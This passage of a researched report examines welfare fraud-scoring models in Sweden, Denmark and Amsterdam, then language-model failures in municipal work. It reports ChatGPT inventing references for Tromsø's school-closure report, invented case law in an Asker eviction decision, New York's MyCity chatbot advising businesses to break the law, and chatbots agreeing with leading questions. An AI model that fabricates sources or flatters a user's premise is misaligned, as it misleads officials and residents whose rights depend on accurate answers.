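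Absence data are a better starting point for a check because they reveal specific discrepancies, such as a parent having worked on a day for which she claimed the benefit. The data cannot show whether the child was ill, so a parent who stays home with a healthy child will still pass the check.

Withdrawing a model does not guarantee that staff will treat people equally. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, found that seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, seldom look for ethnic discrimination unless someone complains. Försäkringskassan was one of the few that had begun to look without a complaint. It had colleagues listen in on each other's phone enquiries, and it has found that caseworkers tend to assume that people with foreign-sounding names do not speak Swedish. The caseworkers write to these people instead of phoning, which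 can make the case take longer. The government has since commissioned support for agencies that need to examine such risks (Regeringen, *Uppdrag om stöd i myndigheters arbete med att undersöka och hantera risker*, 2026).

### Unusual homes and foreign ties in Denmark

Udbetaling Danmark uses its models on people who already receive a benefit. Its Joint Data Unit links public registers and runs models on the combined data to produce an *undringsliste*, a list of cases that raise questions. Control staff at the agency or in the municipalities then investigate. Tip-offs from neighbours or from other authorities can also lead to such an investigation.

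Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) lists the registers, which cover addresses and moves, citizenship, place of birth, family relationships, housing, income, tax, company ownership, health, student grants and cars. The law also lets the authority collect data on other members of the household without their consent. In 2019 Udbetaling Danmark was using up to 60 algorithms for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty's researchers obtained documents on four of them, with many variables blacked out.

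One of the four, "Really single", concerns benefits that pay more to people who live alone, such as the child allowance for single parents and a pension supplement. Its known inputs include income, the size of the home, the number of rooms, earlier partners and how long someone has lived in the area. The model uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. This method doesn't need data on which past claims were wrong, so the model measures how unusual a household is. The authority assumes that unusual households are more likely to cheat.

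The researchers write in GIJN's *How We Did It* that inputs on housing and residence appear to weigh heavily in the score. They fear that the model will pick out multigenerational households, which are more common among migrants, and families with more than two children. The law does not define what counts as an unusual living arrangement.

The authority uses "Model abroad" to find people who have left Denmark without reporting it. The model uses citizenship, travel in and out of the country, property, bank accounts and other data to estimate how strong a person's ties to other countries are compared with those of other recipients. The authority then gives priority to groups with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. According to the documents, it uses foreign ties only to narrow the search, not to identify fraud directly. This makes little difference to the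 people in those groups, who are still more likely to be checked. A recorded departure is relevant evidence because living abroad can affect the right to a benefit, but foreign citizenship is a much cruder guide, as it was in the Dutch childcare model.

The model for "fictitious employment" is meant to detect people who claim maternity benefit on the basis of a sham job. Its developers had only about 30 cases to train it on, and these included only frauds the authority had managed to detect. The method, naive Bayes, compares how common each characteristic is among known frauds and among other claims. Suppose 3 of the 30 frauds (10 per cent) involved a relative's company, compared with 2 per cent of other claims. The characteristic would then be five times as common among frauds. If 4 of the 30 involved a relative's company, the ratio would rise to 6.7, so a single case could change the scores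 of everyone who works for a relative.

### What the Danish evidence can prove

Amnesty International concludes that Udbetaling Danmark discriminates directly on grounds of nationality, ethnicity and migration status. The documents show that "Model abroad" uses citizenship as an input and that ties outside the European Economic Area affect who gets priority. This is evidence of different treatment by design, and establishing it doesn't require outcome data. Whether the different treatment is unlawful depends on whether the authority can justify it.

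The evidence on "Really single" and the other models shows a risk of discrimination, but researchers would need outcome data for different groups to demonstrate that discrimination occurred. Udbetaling Danmark refused a joint audit and access to code and data. It said that it held no demographic data on the people it scores and that it continually overwrites the list of high-risk cases. If so, the authority itself cannot check whether its models wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Only the Swedish material can be used to measure wrongful flags, because the reporters there had outcome data, although they did not have the model. The researchers in Denmark had parts of the model but no outcome data.

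Interviews in the Danish study show that a check can harm people even when the final decision is right. One person described life under investigation as "sitting at the end of the gun". Organisations working with disabled people and migrants helped to recruit the participants, so they do not represent all recipients. Their accounts also do not separate the effects of the models from those of ordinary municipal checks.

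Udbetaling Danmark replied that it makes no automated decisions to anyone's detriment, because a caseworker reviews each case before the authority acts on it. The researchers accept that caseworkers review the cases, but they object to the selection itself and to the amount of personal data it requires.

Amnesty and Udbetaling Danmark also disagree about whether the system is social scoring, which the AI Act prohibits. Amnesty argues that the models rate people's trustworthiness from personal characteristics, using data that authorities collected for other purposes, and that a high score leads to worse treatment. Udbetaling Danmark answers that its controls have a clear purpose, are proportionate and help it pay the right benefits. The answer depends largely on how closely the data relate to the benefit. Information about who lives in a home is clearly relevant to an allowance for single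 parents, so the ban fits that part of the system poorly. The authority's case for using citizenship data is weaker. It gave the researchers no detailed evidence or independent assessment to support its claim of proportionality, and they want it to pause the system until it does.

### Sanctions for reports that people had sent

The Swedish Public Employment Service, Arbetsförmedlingen, had a simpler system. Jobseekers must report each month what they have done to find work. Someone who does not send the report can get a warning or lose benefits for a time, according to *Aktivitetsrapportering* (2018) by the unemployment insurance inspectorate, IAF. For people in certain programmes, the service used rule-based automation to check whether they had met their obligations and to issue these sanctions.

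Officials began investigating when they noticed that the system was not producing letters it should have sent to claimants. Their review, finished in 2018, found that between 10 and 15 per cent of the system's decisions were probably wrong, according to AlgorithmWatch, which cited the broadcaster SVT. The service switched the system off that autumn and returned the work to officials, but it told the public only after SVT broke the story in 2019.

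The service put the number of automated decisions on warnings and sanctions at 500,000. If the error rate applies to all of them, between 50,000 and 75,000 were wrong. These figures do not support headlines that as many as 70,000 unemployed people lost their payments, because some of the decisions were only warnings and a person who reports every month can receive more than one decision. The number of people who wrongly lost money is unknown.

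The causes the service named included faults on its website and problems registering paper reports. A jobseeker could therefore hand in the form on time and still get a warning because nobody had entered it correctly. The software applied its rule, but it treated a report missing from the database as never sent. The service promised to correct wrong decisions for people who contacted it. This left claimants to ask for corrections, though some may not have known that software had made the decision.

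The service has extended the deadline when its website fails, but the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Swedish Public Employment Service is severely criticised for lack of accessibility* found that this practice had no basis in law. A rule that makes no allowance for technical failure needs amending before officials or software can apply it fairly. The service later moved to automatic, risk-based reviews of the reports, for which it won an international award, according to WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022).

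### Errors of selection, rules and data linkage

A mother whom the Swedish model selected unfairly could not discover this from her own case, and neither could the students whom DUO visited. Clearing the mother would not have changed the model. Only a comparison between groups reveals unfair selection, and the agency has to correct it in the model or in how staff use it.

A jobseeker who has a receipt for a report can prove an error in the employment service's system without statistics. The service could also have found the pattern of errors without sensitive data, by regularly comparing a sample of its sanctions with the forms and website logs. It discovered the wrong decisions by luck, because the system also failed to send letters.

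Linked data can mislead even when every register is correct. The civil register may show two adults at one address, but their right to a single person's supplement depends on whether they are a couple. A more recent Swedish check has the same weakness. The employment service now compares the IP addresses from which jobseekers log in to find people who are abroad without permission, and it had flagged about 4,000 people by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025). An IP address shows only where a connection appears to come from, and a VPN can make someone in Malmö appear to be in Spain. Agencies should ask the person before stopping any money, and tell them which record prompted the question.

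Using too little data can also cost people money. Försäkringskassan bases many benefits on a person's registered income, and parents who apply often confirm an old figure without noticing it is wrong. The agency makes only limited checks, and the Swedish National Audit Office's *Out of date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) estimates that this leads to underpayment in about 40,000 cases a year, almost eight times the number of parents the fraud model selected in 2017. A model that searches for overpayments will not find these people, and they are unlikely to complain because they confirmed the figure themselves.

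## Could careful design make fraud scoring fair?

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model without the faults that had discredited the childcare model and Rotterdam's. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a machine-learning system that scored new applications for social assistance. The city followed most of the advice available at the time, but stopped the project in November 2023 after a trial on real applicants.

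Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). People who receive too much have to pay it back, so they are better off if an official finds the error before the first payment. The city also wanted to investigate fewer people. Its caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of applications for investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. Guo, Geiger and Braun reported in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) that more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

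### A readable model trained on old suspicions

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each variable and adds them up. An official could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. The officials who checked childcare benefit applications had received no such explanation.

The model's 15 variables covered earlier applications and benefits, assets, income, addresses and housing. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

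The training data were weaker than the method. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. Officials had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted this label was open to interpretation. Any bias in those choices or labels could pass into the model.

### Experts approved, benefit recipients did not

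The city carried out impact assessments on privacy, human rights and AI, and listed them in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register. It planned for one official to check each flag, a second to investigate and a third to decide on the application. Staff received training and written instructions to counter automation bias. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

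In March 2022, after several meetings with the developers, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, lists the council's objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor and said there was too little transparency and democratic control. It also called the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

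The developers removed age and some other variables from the model and carried on. The council had improved the model but had no power to stop it.

### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Officials re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The city then calculated the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, a measure it chose to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The wrongful flag rate, by contrast, is a share of only those people whose claims did not need investigating.

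On this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

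Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first model on several measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful flag rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

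The gap is 30 per cent on the city's measure, in the second row, but 70 per cent on the wrongful flag rate. Dutch applicants do worse in the last row, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The figures also imply that officials considered 47 per cent of the Dutch cases and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating.

### Why the measures conflict

When errors in claims are more common in one group, a model that is fair on one measure will usually be unfair on another. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, and 100 of group A's claims and 200 of group B's contain errors. In each group, a model flags 60 per cent of the claims with errors and 10 per cent of the correct claims.

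In group A it flags 60 claims with errors and 90 correct ones, so 40 per cent of its flags are right. In group B it flags 120 claims with errors and 80 correct ones, so 60 per cent are right. The wrongful flag rates are equal, but precision, the share of flags that are right, is not. The following formula shows why:

correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (claims with errors ÷ correct claims) × (share of errors found ÷ wrongful flag rate)

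The last bracket is 6 for both groups, but the first is 100 ÷ 900 for group A and 200 ÷ 800 for group B, so the results must differ.

To raise precision in group A to 60 per cent without changing its 90 wrong flags, the model would have to find 135 errors, but the group has only 100. The developers could instead lower precision in group B to 40 per cent by letting the model find only about 53 of that group's 200 errors. Precision and the wrongful flag rate would then be equal across the groups, but the model would find 60 per cent of the errors in group A and 27 per cent in group B. When groups have different error rates, precision, the wrongful flag rate and the share of errors found can all be equal across them only if the model's flags are all correct or all wrong.

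Someone therefore has to choose which inequality matters most, and mathematics cannot settle this. Developers made different choices even within Amsterdam. A team working on another model, which selected addresses for investigation, aimed for equal wrongful flag rates because its main concern was needless investigations (Openresearch.amsterdam).

### Reweighting the training data

The city reweighted its training data to correct the bias against migrants. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and reweighting makes some errors count more than others. In an example from *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024), an error about a 28-year-old counts three times as much as one about an older client, so training fits the model more closely to the younger client's data.

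Amsterdam gave less weight to cases labelled worth investigating if the person had a non-Western nationality, and more weight if the person had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases labelled not worth investigating. Suppose officials labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups contribute about 50. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

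Reweighting is a good remedy if the original difference came from biased investigations. If the difference is real, reweighting spreads the burden more evenly but makes the model less accurate. The city could not tell from its records how much of the difference was real.

When the city repeated the test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in how often flags were wrong had grown substantially, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether its model treated parents differently.

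CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a study that a researcher named Goedhart carried out at the city in October 2020. Goedhart found that formulas meant to make an algorithm fairer do not always work, and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Caseworkers usually sent 7 per cent of applications to investigators, which would have been about 110 of these. The model flagged more than that, although the project was meant to reduce the number, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' were.

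Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low, because cases that needed investigating were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. Suppose half of the training cases needed investigating, but only 7 per cent of new applications do. If nothing else differs, a new application that scores 0.56 has about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation, not 56 per cent.

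Bias also returned, this time in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The caseworkers' mistakes had followed the same pattern.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. Goelzer reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because they analysed results broken down by group, which the city had calculated for them. Flagging more people with about the same accuracy as before also produces more wrongful flags. But the journalists' analysis has a weakness, because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the tests.

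The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications. Guo and colleagues report that they did, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. Both may be describing the procedure in the register entry, in which an official checked each application after the model flagged it. An official who knows the model flagged an application cannot provide an independent comparison.

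### Why the bias changed direction

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. The city had adjusted the model until the gap closed on one set of past applications, and the same adjustment could have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023. Overcorrection does not easily explain the reversal between men and women, because the city had not reweighted by gender and the bias against men remained when the city repeated the test.

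The low threshold may have contributed to the bias by flagging many people with middling scores. If women were more common among them than among the highest scorers, women's share of the wrongful flags would have risen. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the city could not assume that it would also remove the bias.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot produced 100 wrongful flags and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22 per cent gap would then mean that 55 women and 45 men were wrongly flagged. A split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. The gap for nationality seems to have been larger, so chance is a weaker explanation there.

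Results can also depend on how developers divide their data. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* reports that, for another Amsterdam model, a measure of the gaps in wrongful flag rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when the team mixed old and new cases before splitting them into training and test data. The city needed a larger pilot to know how biased Smart Check was, but that would have exposed more applicants to possible discrimination.

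### Was it a success to stop?

On a favourable reading, the process worked, because the city found the problem after about 1,600 applications, while the Dutch Tax Administration had used its childcare model for years. Smart Check cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is little compared with the cost of compensating thousands of people. But the pilot still harmed some people, who went through investigations they would otherwise have avoided.

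Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, told Guo and colleagues that it had used every recommended tool on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He thought nobody could legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what a person will do. He also warned that a model corrected for migrants in general could still treat migrant women unfairly, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The pilot's 1,600 applications would contain only a handful of wrongful flags for many such subgroups, which supports his warning.

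The Participation Council's argument about proportionality is strong because the city processed every applicant's data to find a small number of errors, and in the pilot it found them no more reliably than before. A model that halved the number of needless investigations would be harder to reject as disproportionate, since caseworkers also read every application, though De Zwart's objection in principle would still apply.

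Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whose selection was also biased. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, cited a second official's check on every benefit decision and optional training on prejudice. Neither measures whether caseworkers select people fairly for investigation. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

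### What allowed the city to stop

The pilot was small and temporary, and caseworkers could take over again when it ended. No budget depended on the model recovering money, whereas the Tax Administration had to recoup the cost of its extra checks. The city had also stated beforehand that it wanted fewer, more accurate investigations, and it had measured its caseworkers' mistakes, so the project team could not present a rise in investigations as a success.

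The team wanted about another year to improve the model, but an elected politician, social affairs alderman Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. A month earlier, the city executive had promised the local audit office that it would decide on high-risk algorithms itself and discuss with the city council how to exclude bias (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023)). The council had learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. It endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

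Certainty is too strict a requirement for any selection method, and the caseworkers would not have met it either. A more useful requirement would specify which groups the city will compare, on which measure, and how large a gap it will accept. The city could also have randomly assigned applications to the model or to caseworkers and compared the two under the same conditions.

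## How do language models go wrong in municipal work?

Amsterdam's Smart Check gave each application a score, so the city could count how often a high score led to an investigation of someone with a correct claim. A language model produces text, which can be wrong in more ways than a score and often reads well even when it is wrong. In the Norwegian municipalities of Tromsø and Asker, officials put sources invented by a language model into documents that the municipality relied on. New York's MyCity chatbot gave wrong legal advice directly to the public.

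### What runs in 2026

The municipality of Doesburg wanted its AI phone agent, Iris, to reduce the contact centre's workload, but the receptionist told van Trigt that she had noticed no difference. The centre has the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees, who also run the reception desk. Iris answers some questions itself and transfers other calls to the right department, van Trigt reports. It tells callers at once that it is AI and that it does not share personal data.

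The limit on personal data also restricts what Iris can do for people on benefits. A phone agent can explain how to apply for social assistance without knowing who is calling, but it needs personal data to explain why a caller's payment was late last month, so an official has to take that call.

The Dutch central government has its own chat tool for staff, Vlam, whose name stands for "safe local AI models". The government IT provider SSC-ICT developed it with the intelligence service AIVD to keep data, models and infrastructure under Dutch control. In June 2026 several ministries were using it, and the government expected to roll it out widely later that year, after completing risk analyses and security procedures (Monterie (2026), in *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren*). Officials use Vlam to edit, translate and summarise text and to try out ideas. They may not enter confidential or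 privacy-sensitive information, so they cannot use it to draft a decision on someone's benefit from their file.

In a survey of 285 users, 77 per cent said that Vlam saved them a noticeable amount of time, and the average satisfaction score was 7.1. Neither figure measures how often Vlam's text was wrong. Users also asked for internet search, which a model needs to check whether a judgment or study exists. Running a model on Dutch servers protects the data but does not make the answers more accurate.

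A large majority of the Dutch councillors, aldermen, council clerks and municipal secretaries who answered a survey by the radio station BNR use chatbots, mainly to write, analyse and summarise documents (Dagblad010's *Werkdruk ambtenaren stijgt door groeiende AI-inzet raadsleden* (2026)). Many of the aldermen, clerks and secretaries said councillors' use of chatbots was increasing pressure on officials. If so, officials may have less time to check their own drafts.

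### Tromsø's school closures

In 2021 Tromsø's council decided to have fewer, larger schools. By late 2024 the municipality was so short of money that it risked coming under state administration. On 18 February 2025 it published a proposal to close eight schools, along with a report on the evidence, and invited the public to comment.

Some of the research cited in a report by Tromsø municipality did not exist. The municipality hired the consulting firm PwC to find out why. *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (PwC, 2025) found that the project group had encouraged its members to use AI to make the writing easier, and that they mostly used ChatGPT through private accounts. Someone had ChatGPT summarise an existing text about school size and then asked it for sources, and it gave authors, titles, years and publishers for works that did not exist.

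The order of these steps helps to explain the result. Someone summarising a study already has a source, but here the text came first, and nobody had established that any research supported it. Without retrieval, a model generates references the same way it generates any other text, so it can produce a plausible title whether or not the book exists.

Accounts differ on how many references were false. The broadcaster NRK counted 11 of 18, according to *KI-skandalene avslører et større problem i offentlig sektor* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026), while PwC listed seven. NRK and PwC may have defined "false" differently, since a reference can combine a real researcher with a title that the researcher never wrote. Reporters at the local newspaper iTromsø phoned researchers cited in the report and learned that references and quotations attributed to those researchers did not exist.

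The reporters later won access to the chat logs. NRK found that an employee had requested sources to support claims in favour of fewer and larger schools. *Skolen min*, an account of iTromsø's work by Giske, Skog and colleagues at the newspaper, adds that the project leader told ChatGPT not to check the quality of the text and sources. In September 2025 the newspaper also reported that the municipality had asked ChatGPT which schools could close.

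PwC had concluded in June that the use of AI did not affect the proposal, because the council had already decided on fewer and larger schools. The council's decision explains the proposal's general direction, but not the choice of those eight schools. PwC also found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure, so it had little basis for ruling out any influence from ChatGPT. The newspaper overstates ChatGPT's role when it writes that the municipality generated the whole report with it, since its own reporters found that many pages were copied without attribution from older reports.

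### How the references got through

Tromsø had a policy that staff should never trust AI text without checking it. The municipality announced the policy on its intranet in September 2024, partway through the project, but gave no training. It had decided it was not ready to give all staff the paid version of Copilot, but it sometimes paid for individual ChatGPT accounts if a manager approved. AI was not among the 21 risks listed in the project's risk analysis.

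Each author was responsible for checking their own text, and members of the working group seldom read what the others had written. Someone left a comment in the draft asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up. The working group told PwC that it had started checking the reference list but never finished, partly because it lost two days when managers brought the deadline forward. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the project group presented them to school and nursery heads the following Monday. PwC judged the managers' review too general to catch such errors.

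Staff at the university in Tromsø found the false references while preparing the teacher education department's response to the consultation. They alerted the press, and iTromsø published the first story on 27 March, more than five weeks after the report came out. By then the municipality had held public meetings on the closures. The reporters had searched for the missing works in library catalogues and the national research register, a check any official could have made before the report was released.

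The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. iTromsø reported that the head of education and the municipal director both had to leave, although the director resigned only that September, after a procurement scandal and new whistleblower complaints. PwC recommended that someone check the text and references of every such document before it goes out for consultation or to politicians.

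### An eviction in Asker

In Asker, near Oslo, activists occupied land in Hurummarka to protest against a planned explosives factory. The newspaper VG revealed that the municipality's decision against them relied on case law invented by an AI tool. Stokke (2026) mentions one invented judgment in *Asker kommune vinner anti-pris for KI-bommert*, while Nygård-Hansen refers to several. Nygård-Hansen writes that the police refused to help evict the protesters because the decision's legal basis was invalid.

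Asker upheld its decision after the error became known. A municipality can defend doing so if valid legal grounds remain and an official has reconsidered the case without the invented judgment. In September 2026, Humanistisk Ungdom, a humanist youth organisation, gave Asker its annual prize for uncritical thinking. It thought the most serious part of the affair was that Asker had missed the error and then kept the decision.

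Asker's municipal director, Lars Bjerke, admitted that the municipality had made a fool of itself and promised to update its AI guidelines. Unlike Tromsø, Asker had already offered courses and had guidelines in place for some time. Training may reduce such errors, but it did not prevent this one.

The eviction required help from a second authority, the police, which gave them a reason to examine its legal basis. A refusal of social assistance takes effect without a second authority's help. If the refusal cites an invented judgment, the first person outside the municipality to read it will probably be the applicant, who may have neither the money for a lawyer nor any reason to doubt that the judgment exists.

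Checking a legal database will not reveal some errors of this kind. In September 2026 the Gulating appeal court overturned a district court order amid suspicion that AI had helped to write it (Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026)). The order did not address the plaintiff's argument and discussed several that nobody had made. An AI-drafted memo could misstate an applicant's circumstances in the same way, and only someone who knows the file or the applicant would notice.

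### Wrong legal advice in New York

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it was advising them to break the law. The chatbot told landlords they did not have to accept tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. It also said shops could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020.

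No official read these answers before they reached the public. A landlord who followed the advice could break the law, and the tenant he turned away would never see the conversation. Eric Adams, then the mayor, kept the chatbot online and defended it as a pilot that would improve. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money.

The Markup ran its tests in early 2024, on a system built with the models of that period. The ChatGPT answers in the Tromsø case date from 2024 or early 2025. Models have improved considerably since then, so neither case shows how often a chatbot would make such mistakes at the end of 2026.

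### Five kinds of failure

Fabrication by language models has no close counterpart in the older welfare systems. The Swedish employment service's software wrongly treated jobseekers' reports as never sent, but the service could trace that error and fix its causes. When a language model invents a judgment, the error does not come from a faulty record that someone could correct.

A municipality can still make fabrications easier to catch by linking each statement to a passage that the reader can open. iTromsø's reporters built such a tool to search thousands of pages about the same schools. It retrieved passages, re-ranked them by relevance before the model answered, and gave precise references so that reporters could check the answer. The reporters' praise for the tool's accuracy is not an independent assessment, but the links are useful even if the model often errs.

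A chatbot can also accurately repeat an outdated source. Suppose a municipality raises an income limit in January but leaves last year's leaflet among the chatbot's documents. The search may fetch the leaflet, and the model will give the old limit. Försäkringskassan has the same problem with out-of-date incomes. In both cases the software works as intended, and comparing the output with the source will not reveal the error. Someone has to be responsible for keeping each document current, including those that municipalities such as Montferland supply alongside their website text.

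A third kind of answer is correct in general but wrong for the person who asked. Suppose the social assistance norm is 1,400 euros a month for a single person and 2,000 for a couple. A man who earns 1,500 euros a month and lives with a partner who has no income asks about the limit. The chatbot replies that people who earn more than 1,400 euros usually get nothing. That is true of people who live alone, but this couple would be entitled to 500 euros a month. Danish register data on shared addresses can mislead in a similar way.

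Privacy safeguards can make this failure more likely. Montferland's chatbot, Mai, answers general questions and in principle processes no personal data, so it does not identify the person asking. It could still ask whether that person lives alone, since the answer would not identify them. If a chatbot gives the limit without asking such questions, it protects the resident's privacy, but the resident may miss out on the benefit.

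Leading prompts produce errors that suit the person asking. In Tromsø the employee wanted evidence for larger schools, and ChatGPT supplied it. Similarly, Dutch officials who received a high risk score without an explanation looked for something wrong and often found it. But a human adviser may raise opposing arguments without being asked, as the State Advocate did when the Dutch tax authority consulted him about childcare benefit. An official can ask a language model for evidence on both sides, but then has to look up the sources it cites.

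A chatbot may agree with a resident who asks a leading question, such as "my nephew is only staying for the summer, so I don't need to report it, do I?" If the nephew's stay affects the resident's benefit, the resident may later have to repay money.

Finally, a chatbot may answer a question it should have passed to an official. The software robot in Trelleborg followed a simple rule and left refusals to caseworkers. A chatbot has to detect from a resident's own words that a question is beyond it, and the resident may not mention the fact that makes the case difficult. Montferland introduced Mai to replace its live chat and shorten waiting times, according to Gemeente Montferland's *DPIA Chatbot 2.0* (2024). Residents could then get answers at any hour but could no longer type a question to an employee. Doesburg's system of transferring calls is better, provided that Iris transfers the right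 ones and someone answers them.

When the handover to an official fails, the resident has to notice the problem and ask for help. The Swedish employment service relied on jobseekers to do this when it promised to correct wrong sanctions for those who contacted it. A jobseeker who loses money at least knows that something has happened, but someone who receives a fluent, wrong answer from a language model may not know that they need to speak to an official.

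A municipality often cannot tell from an answer alone which kind of failure has occurred. If a chatbot states the wrong income limit, the model may have invented the figure or copied it from an old page. An invented figure calls for a change to the model or its instructions, while a figure from an old page calls for a change to the documents. To tell the two apart, the municipality has to store the passages the search fetched as well as the conversation.

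### Officials make mistakes too

Nygård-Hansen argues that the scandals in Tromsø and Asker distract from a larger problem, which is that people make most of the serious errors in public administration. These errors get less attention, he writes, than a single AI error, which can become a national scandal. He cites the Norwegian welfare agency, NAV, which has had to correct mistakes in fathers' parental leave cases. In both municipalities, he adds, people asked the questions, used the answers and passed them on without enough checking.

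He is right about responsibility, and the Dutch childcare scandal shows how much harm officials can do without a language model. The "80% wrong/20% correct" rule was not based on data either. iTromsø reported that Tromsø's school documents also contained about 100 calculation errors, which would have needed correcting even if every reference had been real.

But press attention is a poor guide to how often either kind of error occurs. Invented references make good news stories partly because anyone can search for the missing book, while a chatbot that wrongly discourages someone from applying leaves much less for a journalist to find. Errors in published reports may therefore get too much attention, and errors in private conversations too little.

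Humanistisk Ungdom wants to keep the kind of AI use seen in Asker out of the public sector, because a mistake that would only embarrass a private person can affect other people's rights when a municipality makes it. A ban would have prevented the errors in Tromsø and Asker only if staff had obeyed it. Staff in Tromsø mostly used private accounts, which are hard for an employer to monitor, and a ban might push more of them to use such accounts.

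The useful comparison is between officials who use a language model and officials who do the same work in the same time without one. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers as well as its fraud model and found that both were biased. A municipality could similarly have officials prepare the same past cases with and without the language model, then have a colleague count the errors without knowing which versions were prepared with it.

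## Does review by an official catch the errors?

Försäkringskassan and Udbetaling Danmark both defended their fraud models by saying that an official makes the final decision. Sundsvall relies on the same safeguard for its drafting tool. In experiments, staff who get suggestions from a computer often do better than staff who work alone, but they also accept many of the wrong suggestions. How many errors they catch depends largely on what they know about the case and how their employer organises the checking.

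### Caseworkers with a fallible chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food benefit. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent depending on the participant.

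The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, and participants with a chatbot averaged 70 per cent. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised the average to 57 per cent. These results are a good reason to give caseworkers such a tool, but they don't show that caseworkers can catch its errors. The table gives the share of correct answers to the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

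| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The result for easy questions is the most worrying, although there were only four. Without help, caseworkers answered them correctly three quarters of the time, so most knew enough to spot a wrong suggestion. When they were shown one, they answered correctly less than a third of the time.

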